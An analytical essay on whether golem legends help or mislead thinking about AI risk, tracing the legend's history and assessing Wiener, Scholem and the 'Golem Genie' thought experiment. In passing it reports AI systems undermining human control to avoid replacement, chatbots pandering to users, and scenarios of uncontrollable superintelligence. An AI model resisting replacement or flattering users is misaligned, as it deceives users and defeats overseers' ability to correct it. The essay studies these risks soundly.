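# Whether golem myths clarify or mislead reasoning about AI risk

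## The golem story and the dispute over its use for AI

A golem, in Jewish tradition, is a humanlike figure that a learned man shapes from earth and brings to life with holy names or letters. In the 1960s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the scholar of Jewish mysticism Gershom Scholem both likened the computer to a golem, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have continued to make the comparison. Most of them describe AI as a powerful, obedient servant that slips out of its maker's control, a description that can be called the golem frame. Rabbis, film scholars, columnists and computer scientists have all taken up the comparison, but they disagree about whether it helps people grasp a danger that is otherwise hard to picture or gives them the wrong idea of it.

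### The Prague legend

In the best-known version, set in sixteenth-century Prague, Rabbi Judah Loew builds a man out of clay and brings it to life by putting the name of God in its mouth. The golem cannot speak. It serves the rabbi and protects the city's Jews from attack, and every Friday he puts it to rest for the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem swells in size and goes on a furious rampage. The rabbi hears the news in the synagogue, runs into the street and tears the name out of the golem's mouth, and it turns back into a lump of clay. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot*, an account of a speech that Scholem gave in 1965, gives this outline. *The Golem in Berlin*, Peter Schäfer's introduction to a 2016 exhibition catalogue, adds that the golem has no will of its own and obeys only the man who made it. Both details matter for any comparison with machines.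 Storytellers have varied much of the rest, and *Golem Revival* (Leviant, 2008) dates the first appearance of the Prague legend to the early nineteenth century, some two hundred years after Loew's death.

### The control problem and the specification problem

People who reach for the golem usually want to explain one of two problems in AI safety, and they often run them together.

The control problem is how to keep a capable AI system correctable and stoppable by people. A simple comparison is a car whose cruise control holds its speed after the driver has stepped on the brake. With AI, a further worry is that a capable system might itself find ways around attempts to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".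 The definition covers both systems that actively undermine the people overseeing them and people who passively hand control over.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. They say people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, for example, stays hungry. On this view, enough disruption can make people lose control even if no machine gains it. AI systems that fall far short of superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) can cause that disruption.

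The specification problem is how to state or teach a goal so that pursuing it gives what people meant and not only what they said. One example, also used in the Singapore Consensus, is a chatbot that learns to pander to each user's opinions because developers train it to say things that users approve of. The chatbot disobeys nobody when it panders, because the developers wanted good answers but rewarded approval, and the two differ whenever a user would rather hear something false.

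A machine can have either fault without the other. The developers can switch off the pandering chatbot whenever they like, and the runaway cruise control had a clear goal. Some writers do combine the two. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as Chin and colleagues summarise him, describes the whole problem of control as the difficulty of getting highly capable systems to act reliably on human intentions. But the distinction is useful for judging the golem, because the Prague legend outlined above is about control, not specification. Loew forgets a weekly chore rather than giving a badly worded order. Specification problems appear only in tellings where the golem takes its orders too literally. Even as a story about control, the legend stops short of what safety researchers fear most, because the rabbi has a clear way to regain control and uses it.

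### The case for the story and the case against it

Those who favour the comparison say it makes these problems vivid before they occur. The media scholar Amir Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, writes that the myth seems "more relevant than ever before", and discusses it alongside a 2015 open letter in which AI experts insisted that AI systems must do what people want. The Times of Israel's *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (2026) recounts how a rabbi began an address to the Vatican on the dangers of technology with the Maharal (Loew's traditional title) and his golem, since anyone who wants to understand the existential risk of AI "must look at the original robot". Emily Bilski, a curator quoted in The Dayton Jewish Observer's *What, if not golems?*, is more measured and finds "powerful analogies" in the golem's making and later conduct for AI's possible benefits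 as well as its risks.

There is a serious argument behind this enthusiasm. The Singapore Consensus describes an "evidence dilemma", a phrase it takes from the International AI Safety Report. Early precautions against a new risk may prove needless, but if everyone waits for clear evidence, some risks will go neglected. Someone therefore has to think about the failure before it happens, and most people will not do that from a phrase like "goal misspecification", but they will remember a servant that could not be trusted to stop. Aish's *AI and the Golem* makes the link to specification through the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told only to make paperclips tries to turn the whole planet into them. The essay finds the same failure in a golem that follows instructions literally, and concludes that Jewish folklore had identified the danger centuries before the term "artificial intelligence"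 existed. That claim depends on the age of the versions in question, and the Prague outline, with its forgotten Sabbath, does not support it.

The opposing view is that the story creates false expectations and obscures how AI is made. Someone with the golem in mind expects a monster or a slave that has a body and great strength, serves one master, and at some point flies into a rage. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* project attributes the common idea that AI is an embodied, superhuman intelligence to centuries of such stories. Someone watching for a clay giant may overlook a polite chatbot that agrees with everything she says. On this view, the golem's creation also differs from AI's, because a rabbi shapes a figure and speaks a word over it, whereas companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote, and no one person commands the result.

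Critics also make a milder complaint, that the golem takes up too much of the discussion. In *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), a columnist for The Jewish Link is frustrated that much Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the status of a golem in religious law. He grants that the analogy may seem strained, because a golem is a physical thing of mystical origin and AI is code, but he still thinks it points to something deeper. Vudka, though sympathetic to the myth, accepts that stories about AI can limit engineering and public policy as well as inspire them.

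The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to, because one story can make a real danger vivid and also mislead people about where it will come from. Critics say that the golem hides the makers of AI, but the Argentine writer Joan Cwaik uses it to draw attention to them in *El golem no contestaba* (Perfil, 2026). Pope Leo XIV had warned that giving AI systems rights or a legal identity could conceal human responsibility. Cwaik agrees, and points out that when the golem in the legend breaks things, nobody thinks of putting it on trial, because the fault lies with the rabbi who made it and failed to stop it in time. The story's effect on its audience can't be judged from the plot alone, since it depends a good deal on who tells the story and for what purpose.

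### Sorting the likenesses

Philosophers of science use three terms to analyze comparisons of this kind. The positive analogy consists of the features two things are known to share, the negative analogy of their known differences, and the neutral analogy of features that one has and the other may or may not have. Mary Hesse used these terms in her work on scientific analogies in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces them to the economist John Maynard Keynes.

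People who argue from the golem to AI use similarities between the two to infer something not yet known about AI. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in the same way in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon, and these similarities make up the positive analogy. The differences, such as Mars's colder climate and far thinner air, make up the negative analogy. Earth supports life, but nobody in Reid's day knew whether Mars did, so life belonged to the neutral analogy, which covers properties that may or may not be shared. Reid argued from the known similarities that Mars might share this one too.

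| In the Prague legend | In AI | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A man makes the golem to serve him | Companies make AI systems to do work for people | Positive |
| Letters bring the clay to life | Computers run on strings of symbols | Positive |
| The golem cannot speak | Chatbots answer whatever people ask them | Negative |
| The golem obeys only its maker | One AI system may serve millions of strangers | Negative |
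| The golem escapes control and does great damage | Nobody knows whether a future system will do so beyond recall | Neutral |
| Taking out the name stops the golem at once | Nobody knows whether so sure a stop will always exist | Neutral |

Comparisons between golems and AI can go out of date. In Evolve's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*, Mitch Marcus, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the golem could think but not speak, while ChatGPT speaks very well but cannot think or reason. His point about speech still holds, and Perfil's columnist, Cwaik, builds on it. In the Talmud, a rabbi named Zeira recognises an artificial man because it does not answer him. Cwaik observes that Zeira would get a friendly, well-written reply today. Marcus's claim about reasoning has aged badly. The Singapore Consensus reports that some language models surpass PhD-level experts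 at helping to develop virology lab protocols, and that others are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Hesse also distinguished the similarities across the rows of such a table from the connections within each column, especially the causal ones. In the legend, the golem rampages because its Sabbath rest was missed, and nothing in an AI system corresponds to that cause. Someone who argues that AI will run wild as the golem did, because people made both and both are strong and obedient, is therefore predicting the same effect without the same cause. Good reasons to expect trouble from AI have to come from facts about AI, such as training that rewards the wrong thing.

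The comparison still has some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many analogies aim only to persuade people that an idea deserves a hearing. Darwin wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then looked for facts that natural selection would explain. The golem story can at least persuade people to consider the idea that someone could make a thing they cannot stop.

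The danger is that people keep using the analogy after it stops being useful. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for the patterns of a musical instrument in the light that atoms emit. Quantum theory eventually explained that light in an entirely different way. Those physicists at least had spectra that could prove them wrong. People who believe in an analogy can also entrench it by collecting and arranging evidence to suit it.

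### Two tests, and the evidence for them

A story about AI risk should be judged by whether it leads people to true expectations about AI that they would otherwise lack, and whether it leads them to false ones. Finding it gripping is not enough, since a false picture can be just as gripping. Expectations that people already have from other sources don't count. An engineer who has watched a system exploit the scoring of its own work learns nothing about specification from a golem, and a reader who has already seen *The Terminator* may not have got her fear of machines from the golem story. The same telling can do well on one test and badly on the other, or clarify the risk for one person and confuse another.

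These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Scholars can date old texts to establish which golem stories were told and when. That is enough to check a claim that folklore anticipated the paperclip machine, but not to learn what readers take from the tale today. Analysts can check whether an argument that uses the golem supports its conclusion, and literary scholars can trace the expectations that a whole family of stories invites, but their readings don't measure how other people read the stories. Surveys measure what people believe, but seldom where they got those beliefs. To find that out, researchers need experiments in which one group reads a text that includes the golem and another reads the same text without it, so that any difference in their later answers must come from the golem. Even then, an effect found minutes after reading may be gone in a month.

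None of this establishes which expectations are true. That requires studies of how training shapes a system's behaviour, records of what systems have done, and information about who makes, sells and uses them. This evidence is firmer about the present than about the future. According to the Singapore Consensus, current systems are not capable enough to bring about a loss of control, although some have used their capabilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced. It calls the assessment of this risk more a predictive pursuit than an empirical science, and warns that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a system might do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and adds that safeguards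 are unlikely to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities without deliberate effort. It is therefore a mistake to expect a violent rampage from today's chatbots, but nobody can yet say whether people might someday fail to stop a far more capable system. Until the evidence from the systems themselves is better, there is no basis for crediting or blaming the golem story for that second expectation.

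## What the old golem texts say, and what was added later

Aish's essay credits Jewish folklore with recognizing the danger of a literal-minded machine centuries before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. The modern golem serves a master, follows orders to the letter, grows dangerous and cannot speak. Storytellers added these features at different times over some fourteen hundred years, and literal obedience, on which the essay's claim depends, is among the most recent.

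### Golems without a job

According to Gelbin's *The Golem* (2021), the word *golem* occurs in a psalm, where translators often render it as "shapeless mass" or "embryo". The story that most writers treat as the oldest golem tale does not use the word. It is a few lines long and appears in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), with an English version in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made him and tells him to return to his dust. The passage then describes two other rabbis who study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and through it obtain a calf, which they eat.

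Only the calf in the passage is of much use to anyone. Rava's man does no work beyond going where Rava sends him, and he harms nobody. Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism whom Vudka quotes, thinks making such a man tested the maker's creative power and religious perfection. A rabbi who made a man that could speak would have done something like what God did in creating Adam, so the silence of Rava's man shows how far Rava fell short.

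In the Middle Ages, Jewish mystics in the German-speaking lands turned golem-making into a ritual. Sefaria's *The Golem* includes instructions by one of them, Eleazar of Worms. The mystic purifies himself, puts on white clothing and studies with two or three companions. He takes soil from a mountain place that no one has ever ploughed, kneads it with "living water" into a body, and recites combinations of letters over it limb by limb. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's entry on the golem, the participants could undo their work by walking in the opposite direction and reciting the same combinations in reverse, which made the golem sink down lifeless. Gershom Scholem held that this kind of golem-making had a psychic rather than a practical purpose. The mystics wanted to know how God creates, and were not trying to make a servant.

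One group of medieval legends does contain a warning. In the version Vudka recounts, Ben Sira (by legend the prophet Jeremiah's son) and other sages make a man and write *emet*, "truth", on his forehead. This golem can speak, and it begs them never to repeat the experiment. They rub out the first letter, *aleph*, which leaves *met*, "dead", and the golem turns to ashes. In a thirteenth-century telling that features Jeremiah himself, the golem explains that people may start to worship the two men who made it. The Ascended Master Encyclopedia, an esoteric website that draws on Scholem, describes a variation in which the words on the forehead are "God is truth" and the golem itself erases the letter, leaving "God is dead". In another version, included in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence*, Jeremiah rebukes Ben Sira for making a golem at all.

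These legends come closest in the older literature to a warning about artificial creatures, but the danger in them is idolatry. The golem does nothing wrong and has better judgement than its makers, and erasing one letter is enough to destroy it.

### The servant that outgrows its maker

By the seventeenth century the golem had become a servant. A Polish kabbalist reported hearing that a Rabbi Eliyahu had made a creature that "performed hard work for him, for a long period", and that it turned to dust when he eventually removed the word *emet* from its neck. The golem is still not a threat in this account. Eliyahu was a real person, the rabbi of Chełm in eastern Poland, who died in 1583.

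The threat appears in a letter by the Christian German poet Christoph Arnold, which a fellow German published in 1674. Gelbin calls it the template for today's golem story. Arnold claimed that Jews customarily make a silent man out of clay to help with the housework. It starts out very small but grows a little every day until it is stronger than the people of the house, who then become frightened and remove the *aleph*. Rabbi Elias, as Arnold calls Eliyahu, waited too long, and his golem grew so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead. In the passage quoted in Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem*, he told the golem to take off his shoes, expecting to erase the letter when it bent down. He erased it, but the golem turned back into mud and fell on him, crushing him under its weight.

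Unlike the golem of the Prague rampage, this one never rebels, and it is obeying an order when it kills its master. It is dangerous because it keeps growing until its master can no longer easily reach its forehead, where it has to be stopped, and because stopping it late is itself deadly. For anyone worried about the control problem, this is arguably a better story than the Prague one, where the rabbi can still reach the golem's mouth.

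Eliyahu's descendants also told the story. In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Jacob Emden wrote down what he had heard from his father, and *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* (Leiman, 2007) reproduces the passage. In his account, Eliyahu saw that the golem kept growing and feared that it would destroy the universe. He removed the holy name from its forehead, and his face was scarred in the process. So at least one Jewish text from before the industrial age has a maker who fears that his creation will end the world, though Emden mentions it as an aside.

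Jakob Grimm, the elder of the Brothers Grimm, published a short retelling of Arnold's account in a literary journal in 1808. He set it among the Polish Jews and named no town or rabbi. His golem cannot speak but understands commands reasonably well, does all sorts of housework and is never allowed out of the house alone. It grows every day, and the story ends as Arnold's does. Arnold's account had come down through Christian books such as Johann Jakob Schudt's of 1714, which treated the golem as a sign of Jewish sorcery.

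### The golem moves to Prague

None of these versions involves Rabbi Loew. Edan Dekel and David Gantt Gurley, who have spent two decades tracing how he came into the story, report in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (2025) that the earliest known Prague version is in a footnote to an 1834 comic novel by Seligmann Kohn. A blog post, *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), summarises the footnote. Kohn says that "golem" means "servant" in Hebrew and Persian, which is wrong for Hebrew but shows how he thought of the creature. His rabbi gives the golem one slip of paper for weekdays and another for the Sabbath. One Friday night he forgets to change it, and as the congregation sings the Sabbath psalm the golem makes such a commotion that the whole building sways. The rabbi interrupts the prayers and puts the weekday paper back in. The golem calms down without having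 crushed anyone, and it remains in service.

*Der Golem*, the 1847 version by the Bohemian Jewish physician Leopold Weisel, remained the standard telling for the next sixty years, according to the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, an account of Dekel and Gurley's research. In it, the golem chops wood, fetches water and sweeps, but goes into a frenzy when the rabbi misses a Sabbath. Gurley reads the legend as a community's warning about one man who takes too much power by using God's name. But Weisel also calls the rabbi "a skilled mechanic" who built himself an automaton, and Gelbin thinks the story reflects the Enlightenment's confidence in technical progress because the rabbi comes to no harm.

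The heroic golem came later still. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a little-known Warsaw rabbi, published a book of tales in which Loew makes a golem named Yossele to defend the Jews of Prague against the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christian children for their rituals. Rosenberg claimed to have found the book and named Loew's son-in-law as its author. In the foreword, which opens Posen Library's *The Golem*, he offers readers a treasure that had been "lying in a library for three hundred years" and complains that some people call the whole story a mere legend. Leviant compares the ruse to Defoe's in *Robinson Crusoe* and adds that some people still believe it. The version most people now know, in which a protector of the ghetto runs wild on a Friday night, combines Rosenberg's hero with the forgotten Sabbath from Weisel's version.

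| Version | Does the golem serve? | Does it obey too literally? | Does it grow dangerous? | Does it speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rava's man, Talmud | No, though he goes where Rava sends him | No | No | No |
| Jeremiah tale, thirteenth century | No | No | No, but it warns of idolatry | Yes |
| Arnold's letter, 1674 | Yes, with housework | No | Yes, it grows daily and crushes the rabbi | No |
| Grimm, 1808 | Yes, with housework | No | Yes, in the same way | No |
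| Weisel, 1847 | Yes, with chores | No | Yes, when the rabbi misses the Sabbath | No |
| Rosenberg, 1909 | Yes, mainly as a guard | Yes, in the kitchen and fishing tales | Mainly to the Jews' enemies | No |

### How early is the runaway servant?

Brian Lancaster, a psychologist who writes on the Kabbalah, argues that the early stories did not portray the golem as a slave or as a creature that grows out of control and threatens its makers. He thinks those ideas entered the stories later, as people's outlook on modern science changed. Writers on AI have repeated his claim.

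Lancaster is right about the dates if "early" means the Talmud and the medieval mystics. The Jewish Virtual Library's entry likewise treats the servant who becomes dangerous as a new motif, and the Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* finds that the story did not take shape before the seventeenth century. But the runaway servant still predates the machine age. Arnold's letter of 1674 has both the slave and the runaway, about a century before steam engines drove factories, and Grimm in 1808 was repeating what had long been in print. Both motifs may have circulated orally for some decades before anyone wrote them down, since Eliyahu died in 1583 and his descendants had their own version.

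Lancaster's explanation is weaker than his dating. Arnold lived in the age of Newton, so new attitudes to science could have influenced the tale, but it contains no science. Arnold's golem is a household servant with a word on its forehead. Mechanics first appear in Weisel's version, at least 170 years after the earliest stories of a golem outgrowing its master.

### The search for a literal-minded golem

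A commenter on an internet forum where people discuss AI risk asked whether any version of the golem tale is really about that risk. They had looked for a golem that fastidiously follows its instructions beyond their intended meaning and found none. They suggested that people might be confusing the golem with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and traced the same mistake in their own memory to Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Feet of Clay* (1996), in which golems tend to continue a task forever unless told to stop. The suspicion was reasonable, because a paper on AI that coins the term "Golem Genie" takes its example of a too-literal golem from the same novel.

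Such a tale does exist, however, and it predates Pratchett. The contents list published with *The Attack on Yossele the Golem*, a chapter from the English translation of Rosenberg's book, shows one chapter on how Yossele carried water for Passover and another on how he caught fish for the Jewish New Year. Katz (2008), in *The Golem and the Passover Connection*, retells the first. Loew's wife, worn out by the holiday preparations, gets permission to use the golem. She wants a full barrel of water in the kitchen, but she tells him to pour water from the bucket into the barrel. While she rests, he keeps pouring, and the barrel overflows into the house. She cannot stop him and runs for her husband, who stops him at once. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *The Golem of Prague* has the fishing story as well. When told that he has caught too many fish, the golem tips the entire basket back into the lake.

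These are true specification problems, because the golem does exactly what the words of the order require and those words leave out the purpose. The Passover tale also has a small control problem, because the person who gave the order lacks the authority to cancel it. Aish is therefore right that a golem of folklore can fail the way the paperclip machine does. But the earliest source found for the tale is Rosenberg's 1909 book, which makes it about forty years older than the first electronic computers rather than centuries older than the idea of AI.

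Even then, Rosenberg may not have invented the plot. In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a boy enchants a broom to fetch water for his bath, cannot stop it and floods the house. The Jewish Press (2014) calls the similarities between the two stories "stark and unmistakable". Scholars disagree about who borrowed from whom. Jewish writers in the 1840s proposed that the golem had inspired Goethe, but Gelbin points out that his poem was also an obvious model for later embellishments of the golem. The dates support her view, at least for the flood. Goethe could have read about a golem that did housework and grew, but the versions printed before 1797 that scholars usually cite do not include a golem that will not stop fetching water.

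Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" had an older source. Lucian, a satirist who wrote in Greek in the second century, tells of a man who overhears a magician's spell and uses it to make a pestle carry water. He does not know how to turn it back, so he chops it in two, and both halves carry water. This is an ancient story about a servant that nobody present can stop, but it is not Jewish and the servant is not a golem.

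### A quotation from the wrong Spinoza

Mistakes about the golem's age survive because writers copy them from one another. John Cohen's *Human Robots in Myth and Science* quotes the philosopher Spinoza as joking, in a satire against Descartes, that if body and mind are joined so loosely that they can separate and reunite at any moment, a golem is no less alive than a person. Cohen also places Spinoza in a line of influence from Descartes to Leibniz. Jon Turney, a later writer on science and culture, took the quotation from Cohen and presented it as Spinoza's.

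A quotation about "the great Rabbi Löw" and his golem was attributed to the philosopher Spinoza without being checked. It comes from a character in Berthold Auerbach's 1837 novel *Spinoza*. The real Spinoza, who died in 1677, seems never to have written about the golem. If he had said this, the Prague legend would be more than 150 years older than any known text of it, and a major philosopher would have been using the golem to think about minds and machines in the age of Descartes.

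Specialists make mistakes too. The blogger who found Kohn's footnote had announced a different "1834" source the day before, and a scholar wrote in to say that the volume had appeared in 1843. The blogger, however, published the correction within a day. Vudka's case is subtler because he quotes his sources accurately. He describes the golem as carrying anxiety about runaway technology "throughout the ages", but in the Talmudic and medieval passages he cites, no golem gets out of control.

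### Whether a parable needs to be old

A defender of the comparison can answer that none of this matters. The story of the boy who cried wolf teaches a sound lesson about false alarms whether or not it happened. The Passover tale shows the gap between an order and its purpose in a single kitchen scene, and it would do so just as well no matter when it was written. This is correct as a point about teaching, since a forged manuscript can contain a good example.

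The golem stories give little support to the claim that the tradition foresaw AI, which uses their age as evidence. If people who had never seen a machine feared the same failure, the fear would look like an insight into made servants in general rather than a product of the industrial age. That argument needs the dates to be right. A tale from 1909 that probably owes its flood to Goethe adds little to what Goethe and Lucian had already written, and by then people were used to machines that kept running after someone should have stopped them. The story of the growing golem is better evidence, since Arnold and Emden both wrote before the industrial age. But neither explains why a made servant would grow, so their story only suggests that it might.

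A speaker who presents the runaway golem as the wisdom of the ancient rabbis is partly crediting them with what their detractors wrote. The first known text with a dangerous golem is a Christian's report of what Jews supposedly did at home, and Gelbin shows that hostile Christian writers did much to shape the monster that later writers inherited. The dangerous golem also appears in Emden's family tradition, however, so it did not come only from Christians.

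Anyone who wants only the parable can avoid these problems by saying which golem they mean. Doing so would also show how the tales differ from the usual modern summary. The golem in discussions of AI takes its orders too literally, and its maker cannot stop it. No golem in the versions described here has both traits. Eliyahu's golem grows out of his reach while doing as he asks, and the golem that floods the kitchen stops as soon as the rabbi comes home.

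## How the golem has been used to argue about AI

People writing about machines largely invented the golem that takes its orders too literally and that nobody can stop. They had a good reason to, because people tend to expect a dangerous machine to be disobedient. The story of the rabbi's flooded kitchen, in which a servant does damage by obeying, corrects that expectation quickly and without any mathematics. An obedient AI can also be dangerous, which is easy to overlook, so the story clarifies reasoning about AI risk on this point. It is harder to say whether the story supports any conclusion about what AI will do.

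### Wiener, Scholem and the servant that never talks back

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described people he called gadget worshipers. They have no patience with human unreliability, choose meek subordinates, and are delighted that a machine can do a subordinate's work while "never talking back". Wiener suspected that they also want to shift responsibility for terrible decisions onto something else, much as an army issues some blank cartridges to a firing squad. But a servant that never argues with orders won't warn its master about a bad one.

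Wiener illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works tells the family that the son has died in an accident and offers them £200. Wiener concluded that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to do the same. A machine set to win a war game would sacrifice its own side unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory. He had a real case in mind, since he thought the United States and Russia might be considering letting learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

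Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.*, the founding text of the comparison between golems and AI, takes its lesson about orders carried out literally from the tales of the monkey's paw, the jinni and the enchanted broom, rather than from the golem. The golem appears in the title and again near the end, where Wiener calls the machine its modern counterpart. There it stands for the act of creation, which he wanted to discuss under one heading for God, people and machines. Some writers still prefer the other stories. *Why AI Needs Limits* (Karlson, 2026) uses Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice to describe people who build AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software or online) without knowing how to control them.

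Wiener also argued, without appealing to magic, that people usually get what they want through feedback, by checking how things are going and turning back if they dislike the result. They can't do this if nobody can inspect a machine's work until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take control.

A year later Scholem made the comparison at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. He had suggested naming its new computer Golem Aleph, and its builder agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain why. The speech was partly a joke. According to the National Library of Israel, Scholem said the old Kabbalists would have been glad to learn that their twenty-two letters had been reduced to two symbols, zero and one. He admitted that the likeness was imperfect, because the computer did not look like a man and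 later models would be smaller, whereas the golem grew. He doubted that the Prague golem could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able to learn, and he congratulated the engineers on it.

The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* quotes Scholem's warning that a golem obeys its creator but may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control". He did not connect this danger with learning, which he considered an improvement on the original golem. Many people who now worry about AI would connect the two, because a machine that keeps learning may do things its makers did not plan for.

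Allen Newell, who helped create two of the earliest AI programs, thought that Wiener and others had exaggerated the danger and overstated how rigidly machines make decisions. He was right about rigidity, at least for today's language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text), which usually cope well with a loosely worded request. But a machine can understand what people mean without aiming for it, so his reply doesn't remove the worry.

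### The Golem Genie

The most developed argument that uses the golem's name is a thought experiment in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were responding to a popular proposal to make a superintelligent machine safe by programming it to want what we want. They thought this was much harder than it sounds, because nobody has managed to write down what we want.

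They ask the reader to imagine a visit from a genie so powerful that nothing can stop it. The genie gives you fifty years to prepare a set of consistent moral principles, which you must hand over when it comes back and cannot amend later. It will enforce them with great precision throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

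Suppose you choose hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most pleasure. The genie then uses every available resource to fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each running the same blissful experience in an endless loop. The genie has done exactly what you asked, but friendship, art and everyone you know are gone.

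Muehlhauser and Helm consider several other moral theories and find problems with each, though by this point they are discussing a machine rather than the genie. A machine told to minimise human suffering would find a painless way to kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires might rewire their brains so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground, if that were easier than building a world that satisfies the desires they already have. Strict rules fail too, because they can conflict with one another or leave some situation uncovered. Philosophers have found counterexamples to every moral theory so far proposed, and each counterexample suggests what the genie might do with that theory.

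Muehlhauser and Helm attribute the danger to two properties of the genie, which they call superpower and literalness. A catastrophe requires both. Suppose a hospital director tells a manager only to shorten the waiting list. A manager who took this too literally but had little power might discourage a few patients from signing up. One with unlimited power could clear the list by turning everybody away. They argue that a superintelligent machine would have both properties. It could reshape the world very efficiently, and it need not have common sense, which they regard as a set of psychological adaptations that evolved in humans. They conclude that no moral theory yet devised would be safe to give it.

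The genie story is a better analogy than the Prague rampage, whose cause has no counterpart in AI. The genie does harm because it pursues an incomplete goal with great power, and an AI system could do harm for the same reason.

### Danaher's reconstruction

The philosopher John Danaher examined the argument in an essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thinks the thought experiment is clever, partly because it makes people doubt their own moral principles as well as those of whoever might reach the genie first. But he warns that an appealing thought experiment can encourage sloppy reasoning, so he restates the argument about AI without the genie. In slightly shortened form it runs:

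1. If something far more powerful than us has goals that undermine ours, doom is likely to follow.
2. Any superintelligent AI we create is likely to be far more powerful than us.
3. Any superintelligent AI we create is likely to have goals that undermine ours.
4. So if superintelligent AI arrives, doom is likely to follow.

Danaher considers the first premise fairly uncontroversial. The second is controversial because some people think engineers could confine a superintelligent AI to a "box", where it would answer questions without being able to act on the world. The genie story doesn't support the second premise, since it simply assumes that the genie is all-powerful. Danaher also notes that the argument treats a machine's goals as separable from the parts that carry them out, and that in practice they may not be.

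The genie does bear on the third premise, because it shows that moral theories which sound sensible in a seminar have results almost nobody wants when something enforces them without limit. This is good evidence that human values are hard to state. It is a reason to expect hostile goals in a machine only if the machine gets its goals from stated principles and follows them without common sense.

Danaher separates two ways of giving a machine values. In the top-down way, a programmer writes the values or rules into the code. In the bottom-up way, engineers build a machine that learns and then teach it case by case. The genie wants a finished list of principles in fifty years and is taught nothing before then, so the thought experiment can test only the top-down way. Muehlhauser and Helm also object to the bottom-up way, but the genie doesn't support that objection.

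They also specify that they mean a future AI with a utility function (a formula that gives every possible state of the world a score), and they expressly exclude the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Companies make language models by training them on examples and feedback, not by writing such a formula. Training can also instil the wrong goal, but it does so in different ways, and claims about those need separate evidence.

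The genie story also assumes that nobody can correct the genie after it has its orders, so a single mistake is fatal. In 1964 Wiener advised avoiding that position. He wanted an expert human translator to criticise a translating machine's work and keep teaching it, and he thought this kind of oversight was even more important for machines that diagnose illness. Leaving out correction is a fair simplification in a thought experiment about specification, but people who come away thinking that a powerful AI must be given the right instructions the first time have learned that from the rules of the story.

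Danaher points out a further difficulty with the proposal to give AI "our" values, one that is easy to miss in a story with one master. If "our" means everybody's, it includes the values of people with violent and self-destructive aims, and a machine that shared those values would not be reassuring. He therefore rewrites the proposal so that the machine gets the best available moral values, but someone then has to decide which values those are.

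Hesse's three kinds of analogy apply to the genie as well.

| In the Golem Genie story | In AI | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| People supply the genie's goal | Developers try to supply an AI system's goals | Positive |
| A stated principle leaves out things its author cares about | A written goal or a scoring rule can do so too | Positive |
| The genie recognises only exact principles | Language models usually cope with vague requests | Negative |
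| There is one genie | Many companies build many systems | Negative |
| The genie can remake the universe | Nobody knows how much power a future system could gain | Neutral |
| Nobody can correct the genie once it has its orders | Nobody knows whether people could always correct such a system | Neutral |

The two positive rows are enough to show that an instruction can be sincere, carefully worded and still disastrous. The prediction of doom depends on the neutral rows, where the genie illustrates the answer but gives no reason to believe it. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge this. They discuss a single AI for simplicity, and add that several competing AIs might be even less predictable.

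### Whether the genie needed to be a golem

In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, posted before the chapter came out, Muehlhauser asked the readers of an internet forum for comments. Several liked the draft very much, but the genie was less popular. One reader said that it "seems forced", and thought the analogy would help neither people who already understood the idea of a superoptimizer (the draft's word for a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals) nor people who did not. The same reader suggested introducing the golem before the technical idea, and admitted that the criticism might be wrong.

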